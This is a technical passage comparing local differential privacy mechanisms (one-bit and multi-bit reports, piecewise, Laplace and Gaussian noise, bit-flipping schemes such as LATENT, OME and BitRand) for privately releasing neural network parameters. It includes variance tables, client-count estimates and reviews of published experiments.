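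*Towards Personalized Differentially Private Learning* points out that any of these reports can replace the bit in the sampling scheme. Wang and colleagues prove that, with sampling, their piecewise and hybrid mechanisms both have a smaller worst-case variance than Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright's method for vectors, at every ε and every d above 1. They do not include sampled one-bit reports in that comparison. At ε = 1, these have the lowest worst-case variance of all, at 4.68dr², compared with 5.29dr² for the hybrid mechanism and 6.22dr² for the piecewise mechanism. This is because leaving out a large parameter causes more error than leaving out a small one, and the piecewise mechanism's variance is already highest for large parameters.

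The order of the mechanisms changes for typical weights because most of them lie well inside the range. The next table gives the variance averaged over the head's weights, in multiples of dr². All three mechanisms sample one parameter at ε = 1 and three at ε = 8. The columns marked "by count" assume that the aggregator averages only the reports it received for each weight and that clients hold similar weights.

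| Mechanism | ε = 1, scaled by d/m | ε = 1, by count | ε = 8, scaled by d/m | ε = 8, by count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-bit | 4.68 | 4.45 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Piecewise | 4.27 | 4.04 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Hybrid | 4.52 | 4.29 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

At ε = 1 the choice between the multi-bit and piecewise mechanisms makes little difference, and the multi-bit mechanism's one-bit report is simpler. At ε = 8 the piecewise mechanism needs about a third as many clients if the aggregator averages by count. Its variance also grows less when the range is loose. With scaling by d/m at ε = 8, doubling r to 0.2, which avoids nearly all clipping, multiplies the multi-bit variance by 4 but the piecewise variance by only 2.5.

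Baek and colleagues found the same dependence on where the values lie when they averaged columns of four real datasets, including housing and credit records. The one-bit mechanism outperformed their own near-optimal design on only one dataset, at ε up to 1, and by at most 0.55%. Network weights may be distributed differently from these columns, so a sender should check how the weights of a public model with the same architecture are spread across their range.

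Unlike the one-bit report, the piecewise mechanism can also serve a single recipient. If the client reports every parameter, the worst typical error falls below r once each parameter has a budget of 2 ln 3, or about 2.2. For the head, the total ε is then about 1,430, compared with 1,520 for Gaussian noise and 1,840 for Laplace noise.

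## How many bits each parameter gets

Several other schemes are called "multi-bit", or are easily confused with the sampled multi-bit mechanism, which sends at most one bit about any parameter. These schemes write every number in binary, flip the bits at random and send the whole string. This is one of the least accurate ways to use a privacy budget, though it seems natural for a model that already stores its weights in 8 or 4 bits. Some published versions look accurate only because they do not satisfy their stated ε.

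### Why longer strings need more noise

To write a weight in l bits, the sender places 2^l evenly spaced levels from −r to r, rounds the weight to one of them and writes that level's number in binary. With l = 4 there are 16 levels, 0.133r apart, numbered from 0000 at −r to 1111 at r. The sender then applies Warner's randomised response to each bit, which is called bitwise randomised response.

Google's RAPPOR, which collects Chrome settings, also flips the bits of a string. Its string contains a single 1 that marks the user's setting, so two users' strings differ in at most two bits and each bit can have a budget of ε/2. Strings that encode numbers can differ in every bit. The codes for −r and r do, and so do 0111 and 1000, although these stand for neighbouring levels. Two vectors of d weights, with l bits per weight, can therefore differ in all dl bits, so the sensitivity in bits is dl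 and each bit gets a budget of only a = ε/(dl).

After the usual correction for flipping, a bit with budget a has variance e^a/(e^a − 1)², a formula that Cormode and Markov (2021), in *Bit-efficient Numerical Aggregation and Stronger Privacy for Trust in Federated Analytics*, also use. The proof of the equivalent form in *Multi-Message Shuffled Privacy in Federated Learning* (2023) shows that the variance is the same whether the true bit is 0 or 1. For small a it is close to 1/a², so doubling the number of bits quadruples it. Adding up the bits, each multiplied by its place value, gives the variance of the whole weight:

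(4r²/3) · (2^l + 1)/(2^l − 1) · e^a/(e^a − 1)².

The table applies this to the 650-parameter head at a total ε of 1.

| Bits per weight | Budget per bit | Chance that a bit arrives unflipped | Typical error in a weight | Clients needed to average the error down to r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/650 | 0.50038 | 1,300r | 1.7 million |
| 4 | 1/2,600 | 0.50010 | 3,200r | 10 million |
| 8 | 1/5,200 | 0.50005 | 6,000r | 36 million |
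| 16 | 1/10,400 | 0.50002 | 12,000r | 144 million |

Going from 4 bits to 8 per parameter removes a rounding error of at most 0.067r and adds about 2,800r of noise. Plain Laplace noise on the whole head needs 3.4 million clients, which is fewer than bitwise flipping needs at 2 or more bits per parameter.

### The top bit does the damage

With r = 0.1 and 8 bits, flipping the lowest bit moves a weight by 0.0008, while flipping the highest moves it by 0.1, half the width of the range. Each bit moves the weight twice as far as the bit below it, so when all the bits have the same budget, each contributes four times as much variance as the bit below it. The top bit then accounts for 75% of the variance, and the top two account for 94%.

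Splitting the budget equally among the bits is therefore inefficient. For small budgets, the variance is lowest when each bit gets about 1.59 times (the cube root of 4) the budget of the bit below. For one 8-bit weight with its own budget of ε = 1, eight equal shares give a variance of 86r², while shares in this proportion, with 38% for the top bit and 1.5% for the lowest, give about 18r². A single randomised bit that indicates only one end of the range does better still, with a variance of at most 4.68r², because at this budget the lower bits add less precision than the top bit loses by sharing its budget.

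### LATENT and OME

*Local Differential Privacy for Deep Learning* (Mahawaga Arachchige, Bertok and colleagues, 2019) proposed LATENT, the best-known bit-flipping scheme for neural networks. It randomises the features of an image, not the parameters of a model. The data owner passes the image through untrained convolutional layers and writes each of the 9,216 resulting numbers in 10 bits. For the MNIST digits, one bit is for the sign, four are for the whole number and five are for the fraction. A server then trains the remaining layers on the flipped bits.

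The full string has 92,160 bits, and the designers correctly take this as the sensitivity. Joining the strings of all the features before randomising does not increase the budget per bit, which is ε/92,160 either way, although the designers say it avoids adding up a separate budget for each feature. At ε = 0.5, a bit would keep its value with probability 0.5000014, which is too close to chance for any network to learn from.

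LATENT avoids this outcome with an extra parameter α, which the experiments set to 7. In even positions, a 1 stays a 1 with probability α/(1 + α), or 0.875. In odd positions, it stays a 1 with probability 1/(1 + α³), or about 0.003. A 0 in any position becomes a 1 with probability very close to 0.125.

These probabilities do not satisfy the stated guarantee. A report of 1 in an even position is seven times as likely if the true bit is 1 as if it is 0, whereas ε = 0.5 allows a factor of only 1.65 for the whole string. In an odd position, a report of 1 is 43 times as likely if the true bit is 0 as if it is 1. In the privacy proof, a factor above 1 for the even positions cancels a factor below 1 for the odd ones. But LDP must hold for every output, including those where both factors exceed 1. If two inputs can differ in every bit, as LATENT's sensitivity assumes, the true ε is about 263,000.

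LATENT reached 96.37% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.5 and slightly less, 95.67%, at ε = 2, even though the smaller ε states stronger privacy. On CIFAR-10 it reached 91% at both budgets, against 79% for the baseline network without noise, although larger images and extra training pictures also helped LATENT there. Mahawaga Arachchige and colleagues observe that accuracy barely changes with ε and attribute this to the high sensitivity. ε enters the probabilities only through e^(ε/92,160), which is almost exactly 1, so α sets nearly all the noise.

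OME, which Lyu and colleagues introduced in 2020 for text representations, has the same probabilities. *Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula, describes an attack on OME and its successor BitRand, and reports that accuracy hardly changed between ε = 1 and ε = 10. If a sender applied OME to the head with 10 bits per weight and α = 7, the true ε would be about 18,500. With α = 1 the stated ε holds, but every bit is then close to a fair coin flip.

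### BitRand

BitRand, by Lai and colleagues (2021), starts from a better idea. As *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models* (2025) describes it, the aim is to put less noise on the bits that matter more to the model. In the formula that Nguyen and colleagues give, the odds of reporting a bit wrongly are

α · e^(iε/l),

where i is the bit's position, starting from 0 at the top, and an upper limit on α depends on ε, on l and on the number of values.

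For the head at ε = 1 with 10 bits per weight, the largest α allowed is about 0.416. The top bit of each weight then arrives unflipped with probability 0.71 and the lowest with probability 0.49, so the lowest bit is useless. According to the variance calculation, the noise should be distributed across the bits in roughly this way.

The total privacy loss across bits exceeds the stated ε = 1. A difference in one top bit shifts the odds by a factor of 2.4. If the top bits of two weights differ, the factor is 5.8, more than the e ≈ 2.7 that ε = 1 permits. All ten bits of one weight use a budget of 4.3, which is more than the stated ε for the whole vector, so the head as a whole has a true ε of about 2,800. A smaller α makes this worse, because it protects the top bits less.

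A sender can still use this idea and account for the privacy loss correctly by choosing budgets for the individual bits that sum to ε over all dl bits. The noise is then at least as large as in the calculation above, about 18r² for an 8-bit weight with its own budget of ε = 1.

### Flipping only the fraction bits

LATENT, OME and BitRand were designed for data. In *Free Privacy Protection for Wireless Federated Learning*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) instead flip the bits of model parameters and count the radio link's errors as part of the noise.

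Randomly flipping the bits of an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number can change its value enormously. The number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits, which set the scale, and 23 fraction bits. The weight 0.05 is stored as 1.6 × 2⁻⁵, and flipping its highest exponent bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁷. Li, Lv and colleagues avoid this by adding a public constant to every weight. If no weight exceeds 0.5 in size, the constant is 3, and every shifted weight lies between 2 and 4, so they all have the same sign and exponent. The client sends only the 23 fraction bits, which cuts traffic by 28%. The server then restores the other nine bits and subtracts 3.

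The client measures the error rate of its radio channel and flips extra bits to bring the total error rate up to a target p. In simulations, 20 devices trained a network of 1.21 million parameters on handwritten characters, and 10 devices trained one of 11.69 million on small photographs. The scheme was more accurate than a Gaussian mechanism designed without accounting for the channel, partly because channel errors in the sign and exponent bits badly corrupted the parameters released with Gaussian noise.

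The stated guarantee is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. Its sensitivity is record-level and covers only one gradient step, although in one comparison each device took 50 steps before uploading. More seriously, the rule for p uses the *expected* distance between two bit strings, with each bit weighted by its place value, so a difference in the lowest bit barely counts. But the recipient sees the lowest bit as clearly as the highest, and the privacy loss from a differing bit depends only on p. Li, Lv and colleagues argue that using the largest distance would overstate the risk and add too much noise, but the definition of differential privacy requires it.

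With the estimated distance of 0.02, 50 rounds and a total Rényi budget of 10 at order 2, the rule gives p = 1/11. That budget allows each round a Rényi divergence of at most 0.2, but a single differing bit that flips with probability 1/11 produces a divergence of 2.2.

At this p, flipping also shrinks every weight towards zero by 18% on average. The server could correct this by dividing by 1 − 2p, which is post-processing, but the convergence analysis treats the shrinkage as part of the error.

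### One bit from each client

Cormode and Markov's bit-pushing method uses long bit strings without splitting the privacy budget. Each client sends one bit of its number, using all of ε to randomize it, and different clients send different bits. The aggregator estimates the average of each bit position and sums these averages, weighted by place value.

The best division gives each bit a number of clients in proportion to its place value. For 8-bit numbers, 128 of every 255 clients report the top bit and one reports the lowest. The variance of the average is then

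4r² · e^ε/(e^ε − 1)² / n,

plus at most r²/n if the clients' own bits differ. The number of bits has dropped out, so a 16-bit number costs no more than a 4-bit one. At ε = 1 the total is between 3.68r²/n and 4.68r²/n, and the upper figure is exactly that of the ordinary one-bit report.

Network weights probably fall near the upper figure, because most of them lie close to zero, in the middle of the range. There the code switches from 0111… to 1000…, so clients with almost equal weights send opposite bits. For a vector, each client must also pick one of the d parameters at random, so the head needs roughly as many clients as with the sampled multi-bit mechanism. A single recipient gains nothing, because it would receive only one bit.

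### Designing for a fixed number of output bits

Flipping bits one at a time ignores the fact that the string stands for a number. Chaudhuri, Guo and Rabbat (2022), in *Privacy-Aware Compression for Federated Data Analysis*, compared three ways of sending a number in b bits that avoid bias:

- Unbiased bitwise randomised response flips each bit with a budget of ε/b and corrects the result.
- Unbiased generalised randomised response treats the 2^b levels as unrelated categories. It sends the true level with a set probability and otherwise a level drawn uniformly from all of them, and the server stretches the values to remove the bias.
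- The Minimum Variance Unbiased (MVU) mechanism starts from a table with a row for each input level and a column for each output. A computer searches for the probabilities in the table, and for the number that each output stands for, that give the smallest average variance. The search may only use tables that satisfy ε-LDP and give the right answer on average.

The search for the table takes a lot of computation, but it runs only once, before any data arrives, and the server and all the clients share the result. To report a number, a client rounds it at random to one of the two nearest levels, with probabilities that make the rounded value correct on average, and then draws an output from that level's row. At ε = 1 the rows have to be nearly alike, so the outputs represent numbers far outside the input range. At ε = 10 using the table is close to sending the true level.

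In a test, 100,000 clients held the same number and reported it at ε = 1, 3 and 5. With 3 bits, MVU had the lowest variance of all the compressed mechanisms, and at larger ε its variance was equal to or slightly lower than that of uncompressed Laplace noise. With 1 bit, it reproduced the ordinary one-bit report.

Baek and colleagues, whose smallest possible worst-case variances appear in the last section, also designed mechanisms with a limited number of outputs. The next table compares their results with those of the simpler mechanisms for one parameter, in multiples of r².

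| Mechanism | Bits sent | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-bit report | 1 | 4.68 | 1.72 | 1.22 |
| Three-output mechanism | 2 | 4.46 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Bitwise randomised response | 3 | 15.3 | 3.74 | 1.60 |
| Generalised randomised response | 3 | 15.9 | 2.46 | 0.67 |
| Baek and colleagues, limited | 4 | 4.00 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Baek and colleagues, no limit | any | 3.99 | 0.87 | 0.30 |
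| Laplace noise | 32 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 0.89 |

Bitwise randomised response with 3 bits is worse than a single bit at ε = 1, 2 and 3. The earlier Three-output mechanism, which adds a middle value to the two ends of the range, needs 2 bits. It achieves about a third of the possible gain over the one-bit report at ε = 1, but more than 80% at ε = 2 and 3. With 4 bits, a mechanism can come within 2.4% of the best that any unbiased mechanism can do for ε up to 3.

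A limit on bits matters only at larger privacy budgets. Baek and colleagues prove that with N possible outputs the worst-case variance is at least r²/(N − 1)², which is 0.11r² for 2 bits and 0.0044r² for 4. The worst-case variance of staircase noise, with no bit limit, falls below the 4-bit bound at about ε = 10 per parameter. The limit also makes the optimization problem non-convex, so they can show only that their 4-bit design is very close to the best possible one.

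For whole vectors, Chaudhuri and colleagues let the privacy loss of each parameter grow with the difference between two values instead of the number of differing bits. The total loss then depends on the vector's ℓ1 norm, as with Laplace noise, and does not rise when more bits are sent per parameter. On vectors of 128 numbers with bounded ℓ1 norm, MVU with 3 bits per number came close to Laplace noise. With bounded ℓ2 norm, the version built for that case did much worse than the alternatives, so they used the ℓ1 version with Rényi accounting and a positive δ. That version did slightly better than two competitors that send 8 and 16 bits per number.

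Chaudhuri and colleagues also trained linear image classifiers with noisy gradients at one bit per parameter. MVU beat a scheme that sends only the signs of Gaussian-noised gradients at nearly all privacy budgets. Training on noisy gradients is closer to releasing parameters than tests on data features are, although it protects single records over many steps. They list as a limitation that the search for the table takes a lot of computation at high bit widths. Few senders would need more than 4 bits, given the figures for that width.

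### Why about ε bits are enough

Chen, Kairouz and Özgür (2020) showed in *Breaking the Communication-Privacy-Accuracy Trilemma* how little a client needs to send. When n clients each hold a vector of bounded length and send b bits under ε-LDP, the smallest possible squared error of the average is of order

d / (n · min(ε², ε, b)).

Once b reaches about ε, more bits do not improve the order of the error. One bit per client is enough for the whole vector at ε = 1, and about eight are enough at ε = 8. These counts hold when client and server derive the reported positions from shared random numbers, as in the last section.

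The numerical precision of the weights hardly affects an average over many clients. The head takes up 20,800 bits at 32-bit precision, 5,200 at 8-bit and 2,600 at 4-bit, but at ε = 1 each client can use about one of those bits. Storing the weights in 4 bits adds a rounding error of at most 0.067r, which is negligible compared with the privacy noise.

Precision does matter to a single recipient who wants every weight. Under generalised randomised response, sending each weight so that it arrives at its correct level 90% of the time takes a budget of 2.2 for a 1-bit weight, 4.9 for a 4-bit weight and 7.7 for an 8-bit weight, since each further bit adds about ln 2 ≈ 0.69. For the head, the totals are about 1,430, 3,190 and 5,030. Releasing a 4-bit model takes a much smaller budget than releasing an 8-bit one, but none of these budgets gives a meaningful worst-case guarantee.

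Rounding a model to 4 bits without adding noise provides no differential privacy, because two models that round to different levels remain perfectly distinguishable. Random rounding doesn't help either, because a weight that already sits exactly on a level always stays there, so some outputs remain impossible for some inputs. Quantised models usually come with scale factors computed from the weights, and the sender has to replace these with public ones or protect them as part of the release.

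### Noise in floating point

The privacy proofs for Laplace and Gaussian noise assume real numbers, but computers store numbers with finite precision. Mironov showed in 2012, in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits for Differential Privacy*, that this mismatch can break the guarantee completely. All four general-purpose differential privacy systems publicly available at the time were vulnerable to his attack.

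The set of possible outputs depends on the private value. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near 0.1 are multiples of 2⁻²⁷. If the true weight is 0.1 and the noisy weight is near 0.001, the noise was about −0.099, which is also a multiple of 2⁻²⁷, so the noisy weight is one too. If the true weight is 0, the noisy weight is just the noise, and numbers near 0.001 are 64 times closer together, so only about one in 64 is a multiple of 2⁻²⁷. A recipient who sees one of the others knows for certain that the true weight was not 0.1, whatever ε the sender chose. When Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, roughly 46 of the head's 650 noisy weights fall within 0.01 of zero, where this test works.

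The snapping mechanism, Mironov's repair for Laplace noise, clips the value, adds carefully generated noise, rounds the sum to a multiple of a power of two at least as large as the noise scale, and clips again. The rounding removes the low-order digits that leaked information, but it loses some accuracy and slightly increases ε.

A cleaner solution is to avoid floating point altogether. The sender rounds each weight to a whole number of steps on a public grid and adds integer noise. Discrete Laplace noise takes the value k with probability proportional to e^(−|k|/b), and discrete Gaussian noise with probability proportional to e^(−k²/2σ²). Every input can then produce every output, and exact samplers exist for both distributions. Canonne, Kamath and Steinke (2020) proved in *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* that discrete Gaussian noise has no more variance than continuous Gaussian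 noise with the same σ and gives the same guarantee under concentrated privacy, which is closely related to the Rényi bound. The sender has to calculate the sensitivity after rounding, because rounding can move two vectors slightly further apart.

Adding whole-number noise makes the message longer. On an 8-bit grid, the head's ℓ2 sensitivity is about 6,500 steps, so at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ the noise has a standard deviation of about 24,000 steps. Each noisy weight then needs about 18 bits instead of 8. Truncating the result to 8 bits is post-processing, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee, but Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that it reintroduces bias. If every client holds a weight at the lower end of the range, truncated noise can only push the reports upwards, and averaging over more clients does not remove this bias.

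Amiri and colleagues (2021) combine Gaussian noise with subtractive dithering. The client adds a random offset, shared with the server, before rounding to the grid, and the server subtracts it afterwards. This makes the rounding error independent of the weight. They count both the rounding error and the Gaussian noise towards the privacy guarantee.

Mechanisms with few possible outputs avoid most of these difficulties because the client only has to draw from a table of probabilities. Baek and colleagues also convert the table to exact fractions and check unbiasedness and the ε bound in exact arithmetic. The guarantees for randomised bits and their 4-bit designs therefore do not depend on how a computer rounds, provided the random draws follow the table exactly.

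## Comparing the three on the same parameters

Suppose a client releases a block of d parameters, each clipped to within r of a public centre, with a budget of ε for the whole block. The table lists the variance of one released parameter. Averaging over n clients divides this variance by n.

| Release | Variance, in multiples of r² | At ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 8d²/ε² | 8d² |
| Gaussian, classical rule | 8d · ln(1.25/δ)/ε² | 94d |
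| Gaussian, exact calibration | 4d · (σ/Δ₂)² | 56d |
| Multi-bit, m parameters sampled | at most (d/m) · ((e^(ε/m) + 1)/(e^(ε/m) − 1))² | 4.7d |

The Laplace variance grows with d², while the other two grow with d. The Laplace and classical Gaussian formulas share the factor 8d/ε², which is multiplied by d for Laplace noise and by ln(1.25/δ) for Gaussian noise. Plain Laplace noise therefore has higher variance than classical Gaussian noise whenever d exceeds ln(1.25/δ), whatever r and ε are. That means 12 or more parameters at δ = 10⁻⁵, where the logarithm is 11.7, and 21 or more at δ = 10⁻⁹.

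With exact calibration at δ = 10⁻⁵, Gaussian noise has lower variance than Laplace noise for 7 or more parameters at ε = 1, 12 or more at ε = 8, and 45 or more at ε = 100.

Laplace noise has lower worst-case variance than the multi-bit mechanism only when the privacy budget per parameter is large. For a single bounded number, *Local Differential Privacy based Federated Learning for Internet of Things* (2020) puts the crossover at ε = 2.32, below which the one-bit report has the lower variance. For a block of d parameters, Laplace noise has the lower variance only when the total ε exceeds 2.32d, or about 1,510 for the 650-parameter head.

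### How many clients one head needs

Take that head with r = 0.1, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and suppose the aggregator wants a standard error of 0.01 in each averaged parameter. That is a fifth of the size of a typical weight. The number of clients needed is the variance divided by 0.01²:

- Plain Laplace noise has a variance of 33,800 and needs about 340 million clients, roughly the population of the United States.
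- Exactly calibrated Gaussian noise has a variance of 362 and needs about 3.6 million.
- The multi-bit mechanism has a variance of 30.4 and needs about 0.3 million.

If the clients release updates that fit within r = 0.01, all three figures fall by a factor of 100, but the ratios between them stay the same.

Most of the gap between Laplace noise and the multi-bit mechanism comes from sampling. If each client reports one random parameter with Laplace noise, at most 0.59 million clients are needed. Sampling therefore reduces the number of clients needed by a factor of nearly 600, and using a one-bit report instead of Laplace noise reduces it by a further factor of less than two.

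Sampling parameters does not reduce the error of the Gaussian mechanism, so a client using it might as well send the whole head. A client that reports one of the 650 parameters can add noise with a standard deviation √650 times smaller, because the ℓ2 sensitivity of one parameter is that much smaller. But it must multiply the report by 650, and it reports each parameter only once in 650 times on average. This brings the noise variance back to 56dr², and leaving parameters out adds further error.

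Gaussian noise benefits from a bound on the length of the vector. If each client clips its head to length 1, the ℓ2 sensitivity falls from 5.10 to 2 and the number of clients needed falls from 3.6 million to 0.56 million. However, the lower client count ignores the error from clipping. The head in the earlier examples has a length of about 1.27, so clipping to 1 shrinks every weight by 22%. A weight of 0.05 loses 0.011, which already exceeds the target error, and adding clients doesn't reduce this loss. A bound of 1.27 leaves the typical head unchanged and requires about 0.9 million clients.

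A length bound helps PrivUnit but not the multi-bit mechanism. At length 1 and ε = 1, PrivUnit needs about 63,000 clients, a fifth as many as the multi-bit mechanism, not counting the privacy budget for reporting the length.

### Larger budgets

The next table repeats the calculation at ε = 8 and ε = 100, with the same target error and, for the Gaussian rows, the same δ. The sampled Laplace row uses 1, 3 and 35 sampled parameters and assumes the worst case for that mechanism, where weights are at the end of their range.

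| Release | Clients at ε = 1 | Clients at ε = 8 | Clients at ε = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Laplace | 338 million | 5.3 million | 33,800 |
| Sampled Laplace | 585,000 | 46,000 | 3,600 |
| Gaussian, each parameter clipped | 3.6 million | 94,000 | 2,300 |
| Gaussian, vector clipped to length 1 | 557,000 | 14,400 | 360 |
| Multi-bit | 304,000 | 28,600 | 2,200 |

At ε = 8, the multi-bit mechanism is no longer the best of the three if the clients can bound the length of the head. Even with the looser bound of 1.27, the Gaussian mechanism needs only about 23,000 clients. Between ε = 1 and ε = 8, the Gaussian variance falls 39-fold but the multi-bit variance falls only 11-fold, because a one-bit report can only indicate one end of the range or the other.

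Without a length bound, Gaussian noise catches up only at a much larger ε. The two are nearly equal at ε = 100, and Gaussian noise is better from about ε = 120. Neither gives a meaningful worst-case guarantee at these values.

Sampled Laplace noise also needs fewer clients than its row shows when most weights lie near the centre of the range. For a typical weight of 0.05 at ε = 8, Laplace noise with one sampled parameter needs about 24,000 clients, fewer than the multi-bit mechanism. At ε = 1, the multi-bit mechanism needs fewer clients even for typical weights.

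### The error no mechanism can avoid

Some of this error would remain under any mechanism. The bound that Chen, Kairouz and Özgür gave for vectors of length at most C puts the total squared error of an average at no less than the order of dC²/(n · min(ε, ε²)), however many bits each client sends. Parameters clipped one at a time can form a vector as long as r√d. The corresponding bound for each parameter is of order

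d · r² / (n · min(ε, ε²)),

up to the point where guessing the centre of the range would do as well.

The multi-bit mechanism's error already has this form at small ε. Sajadmanesh and Gatica-Perez prove that, for a fixed range, the largest of its d errors is with high probability at most of order √(d · log d)/(ε√n), which matches the bound apart from the logarithm. A better mechanism can improve the constant, which is 4.7 at ε = 1, but not the growth with d. To average a model of a million parameters to the same standard error of 0.01, the multi-bit mechanism would need about 470 million clients, and the number needed by any other mechanism would also grow in proportion to d.

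For a single recipient, n is 1, and the bound exceeds r² unless ε is at least of the order of d. This is why, in earlier sections, a single release of the head became more accurate than guessing only at thresholds of ε between 2.2d and 2.8d. No choice of noise can usefully release a whole dense model to one recipient at a small ε.

The bound depends on what the sender can assume about the vector. A shorter length, a sparser update or a smaller block would each lower it, and once the client samples, each helps more than switching mechanisms.

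### Experiments on graph data

Lower variance does not guarantee a more accurate network, because a network may tolerate noise in some parameters better than in others. Most experiments that compare these mechanisms perturb a model's input data rather than its parameters, so they are indirect evidence here.

The comparison closest to the table of variances is in Sajadmanesh and Gatica-Perez's work on graphs. Each node is a user with a private feature vector, and the server can see which users are linked. The server collects the noisy features, averages them over each node's neighbourhood and trains a network to classify the nodes. The neighbours correspond to the n clients. The four graphs have between 500 and 7,842 features per node, far above the crossover between Laplace and Gaussian noise. The one-bit column is the multi-bit mechanism without sampling, so each of the d features gets a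 budget of ε/d. The training labels had no noise in this test. The numbers are percentages of nodes classified correctly.

| Graph, features per node | ε | One-bit | Laplace | Gaussian | Multi-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 1,433 | 0.01 | 45.8 | 43.2 | 59.7 | 68.0 |
| Cora, 1,433 | 2 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 77.2 | 84.0 |
| Pubmed, 500 | 0.01 | 76.2 | 76.6 | 76.4 | 78.9 |
| Pubmed, 500 | 2 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 83.1 | 82.9 |
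| Facebook, 4,714 | 0.01 | 57.0 | 54.2 | 78.2 | 85.8 |
| Facebook, 4,714 | 2 | 84.0 | 84.8 | 92.4 | 92.9 |
| LastFM, 7,842 | 0.01 | 40.5 | 43.4 | 63.6 | 75.6 |
| LastFM, 7,842 | 2 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 63.5 | 85.9 |

The mechanisms mostly rank as expected from their variances. The multi-bit mechanism is first, Gaussian noise is next, and the two mechanisms that split the budget are last. The differences are smallest on Pubmed, which has the fewest features.

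Accuracy sometimes fell as ε increased, even though a larger ε means less noise. On LastFM, Gaussian noise reached 75.1% at ε = 0.1, then fell to 67.7% at ε = 1 and 63.5% at ε = 2, a drop too large for the reported confidence intervals to explain. On Cora, the multi-bit mechanism fell from 68.0% at ε = 0.01 to 64.6% at ε = 0.1, then rose to 83.9% at ε = 1. Sajadmanesh and Gatica-Perez chose the learning rate, weight decay and dropout at ε = 1 and reused them at the other budgets, which may be part of the reason.

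The results at ε = 0.01 are more puzzling, because a multi-bit report has the right sign only 50.25% of the time, even for a feature at the very end of its range. Almost nothing about the features reaches the server, so nearly all of the 68% accuracy on Cora must come from the links between nodes and the clean labels.

Sajadmanesh and Gatica-Perez ran a control with noisy labels at ε = 1. Features drawn at random between 0 and 1 gave 26.4% on Cora, against 63.0% for multi-bit reports at ε = 0.01, and they conclude that the private features add value. But multi-bit reports at this ε are nearly random too. Each has one large positive or negative entry and zeros elsewhere, which may simply mark each neighbourhood more clearly than a vector of positive random numbers does. If so, part of the ranking at small ε reflects which mechanism produces the most useful random tags, an advantage that would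 not carry over to releasing a model's weights.

*Towards Personalized Differentially Private Learning for Decentralized Local Graphs* repeats the comparison on six graphs at ε = 0.01, 0.1 and 1. In all 18 comparisons, the multi-bit mechanism beat the best of the other three by 4 to 35 percentage points, and Gaussian noise beat Laplace noise.

That last result does not fit the calibration the paper describes, which gives each feature a Gaussian budget of ε/d and so loses the advantage of ℓ2 sensitivity. The formula also omits the sensitivity of 2 for features between −1 and 1, which halves the noise. Even then, Gaussian noise would have a larger variance than Laplace noise for any δ below about 0.02, so either δ was larger or the code calibrated the noise some other way. The paper also tests Laplace noise with the multi-bit mechanism's sampling step. This version was consistently more accurate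 than plain Laplace noise, as the client counts above would suggest.

### Image features and a remedy for the noise

In graph learning, the server averages over neighbours. Ha and colleagues studied the harder case, in which a model has to use a single noisy vector without averaging. They compared Laplace noise, exactly calibrated Gaussian noise and PrivUnit, but not the multi-bit mechanism.

One task was to predict a London household's mean electricity use for the next day from the previous 16 days. With only 16 numbers, Laplace and Gaussian noise should give similar errors, and the gap should narrow as ε grows. The measured error under Laplace noise was 1.42 times the error under Gaussian noise at ε = 1 and 1.06 times at ε = 10. The variance formulas for 16 clipped numbers give ratios of 1.52 and 1.13.

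The other main task was to classify photographs from CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with altered images, at the dataset's most severe brightness change. A public network turned each photograph into 64 features, the user randomised them, and a public classifier then picked one of ten classes. Accuracy was 83.7% without noise. At ε = 7.5 it was 11.8% with Laplace noise, 13.2% with Gaussian noise and 29.3% with PrivUnit, where guessing would give 10%. Gaussian noise has the lower variance at 64 features, but both add so much noise that the difference hardly matters.

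Their remedy moves the noise to where the classifier will not notice it:

1. On public data, the designer measures how strongly the classifier's output responds to small changes in each direction of the feature vector. The matrix of these responses is called the Jacobian.
2. The user rotates the private vector to line up with these directions, stretches the ones that matter and shrinks the others.
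3. The user clips the result to a fixed ℓ1 length and randomises it with an ordinary mechanism.
4. Undoing the stretch and the rotation then shrinks the noise in the directions that matter and enlarges it in the rest.

All the settings come from public data, so the privacy guarantee is that of the mechanism in step 3. At ε = 7.5 the remedy raised accuracy from 11.8% to 19.9% for Laplace noise and from 29.3% to 49.8% for PrivUnit. The gain depends on taking the directions from the Jacobian. With random directions, PrivUnit's accuracy fell to about 10%.

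Laplace noise with the remedy beat plain Gaussian noise, so knowing how the recipient will use the numbers mattered more than the choice between the two. The same idea should carry over to the weights of a head. A class score is a sum of weights times features, so passing public images through a public backbone would show which combinations of weights matter most. Ha and colleagues did not test this on parameters.

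### Predicting accuracy without running the model

Zheng and Hu, in *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy*, calculate a lower bound on the probability that a classifier's prediction stays the same when noise is added to its input. They first find how far the input can move, in every feature at once, before the predicted class changes. Then they calculate the probability that the mechanism keeps the noisy input within that region. This gives the bound for any ε without sampling noise.

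Suppose an input of 0.5 can move anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 without changing class. At ε = 2, Laplace noise keeps it in that range with probability 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45%, while the paper's version of the Piecewise Mechanism does so 86% of the time. To reach 80%, Laplace noise needs an ε of about 5.4 and the Piecewise Mechanism 1.8.

Zheng and Hu recommend the Piecewise Mechanism when ε is at least 2 and the input can change by at least 0.1. It was generally the best in their tests on medical records, bank customers and small images of digits, but they did not test one-bit or multi-bit reports. Their piecewise version keeps every output between 0 and 1, the range of the inputs. An LDP report restricted to the input range can't be unbiased, so their ranking suits a single recipient better than an aggregator.

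Gaussian noise came last in the one test that included it, on two features of bank customers. This was partly because the noise was calibrated one feature at a time, where the ℓ2 sensitivity is no smaller than the ℓ1 sensitivity. The test also used a relaxed guarantee with a failure probability of 0.1. The other mechanisms took advantage of this by sending the true data one time in ten, which no sender should accept when releasing a model.

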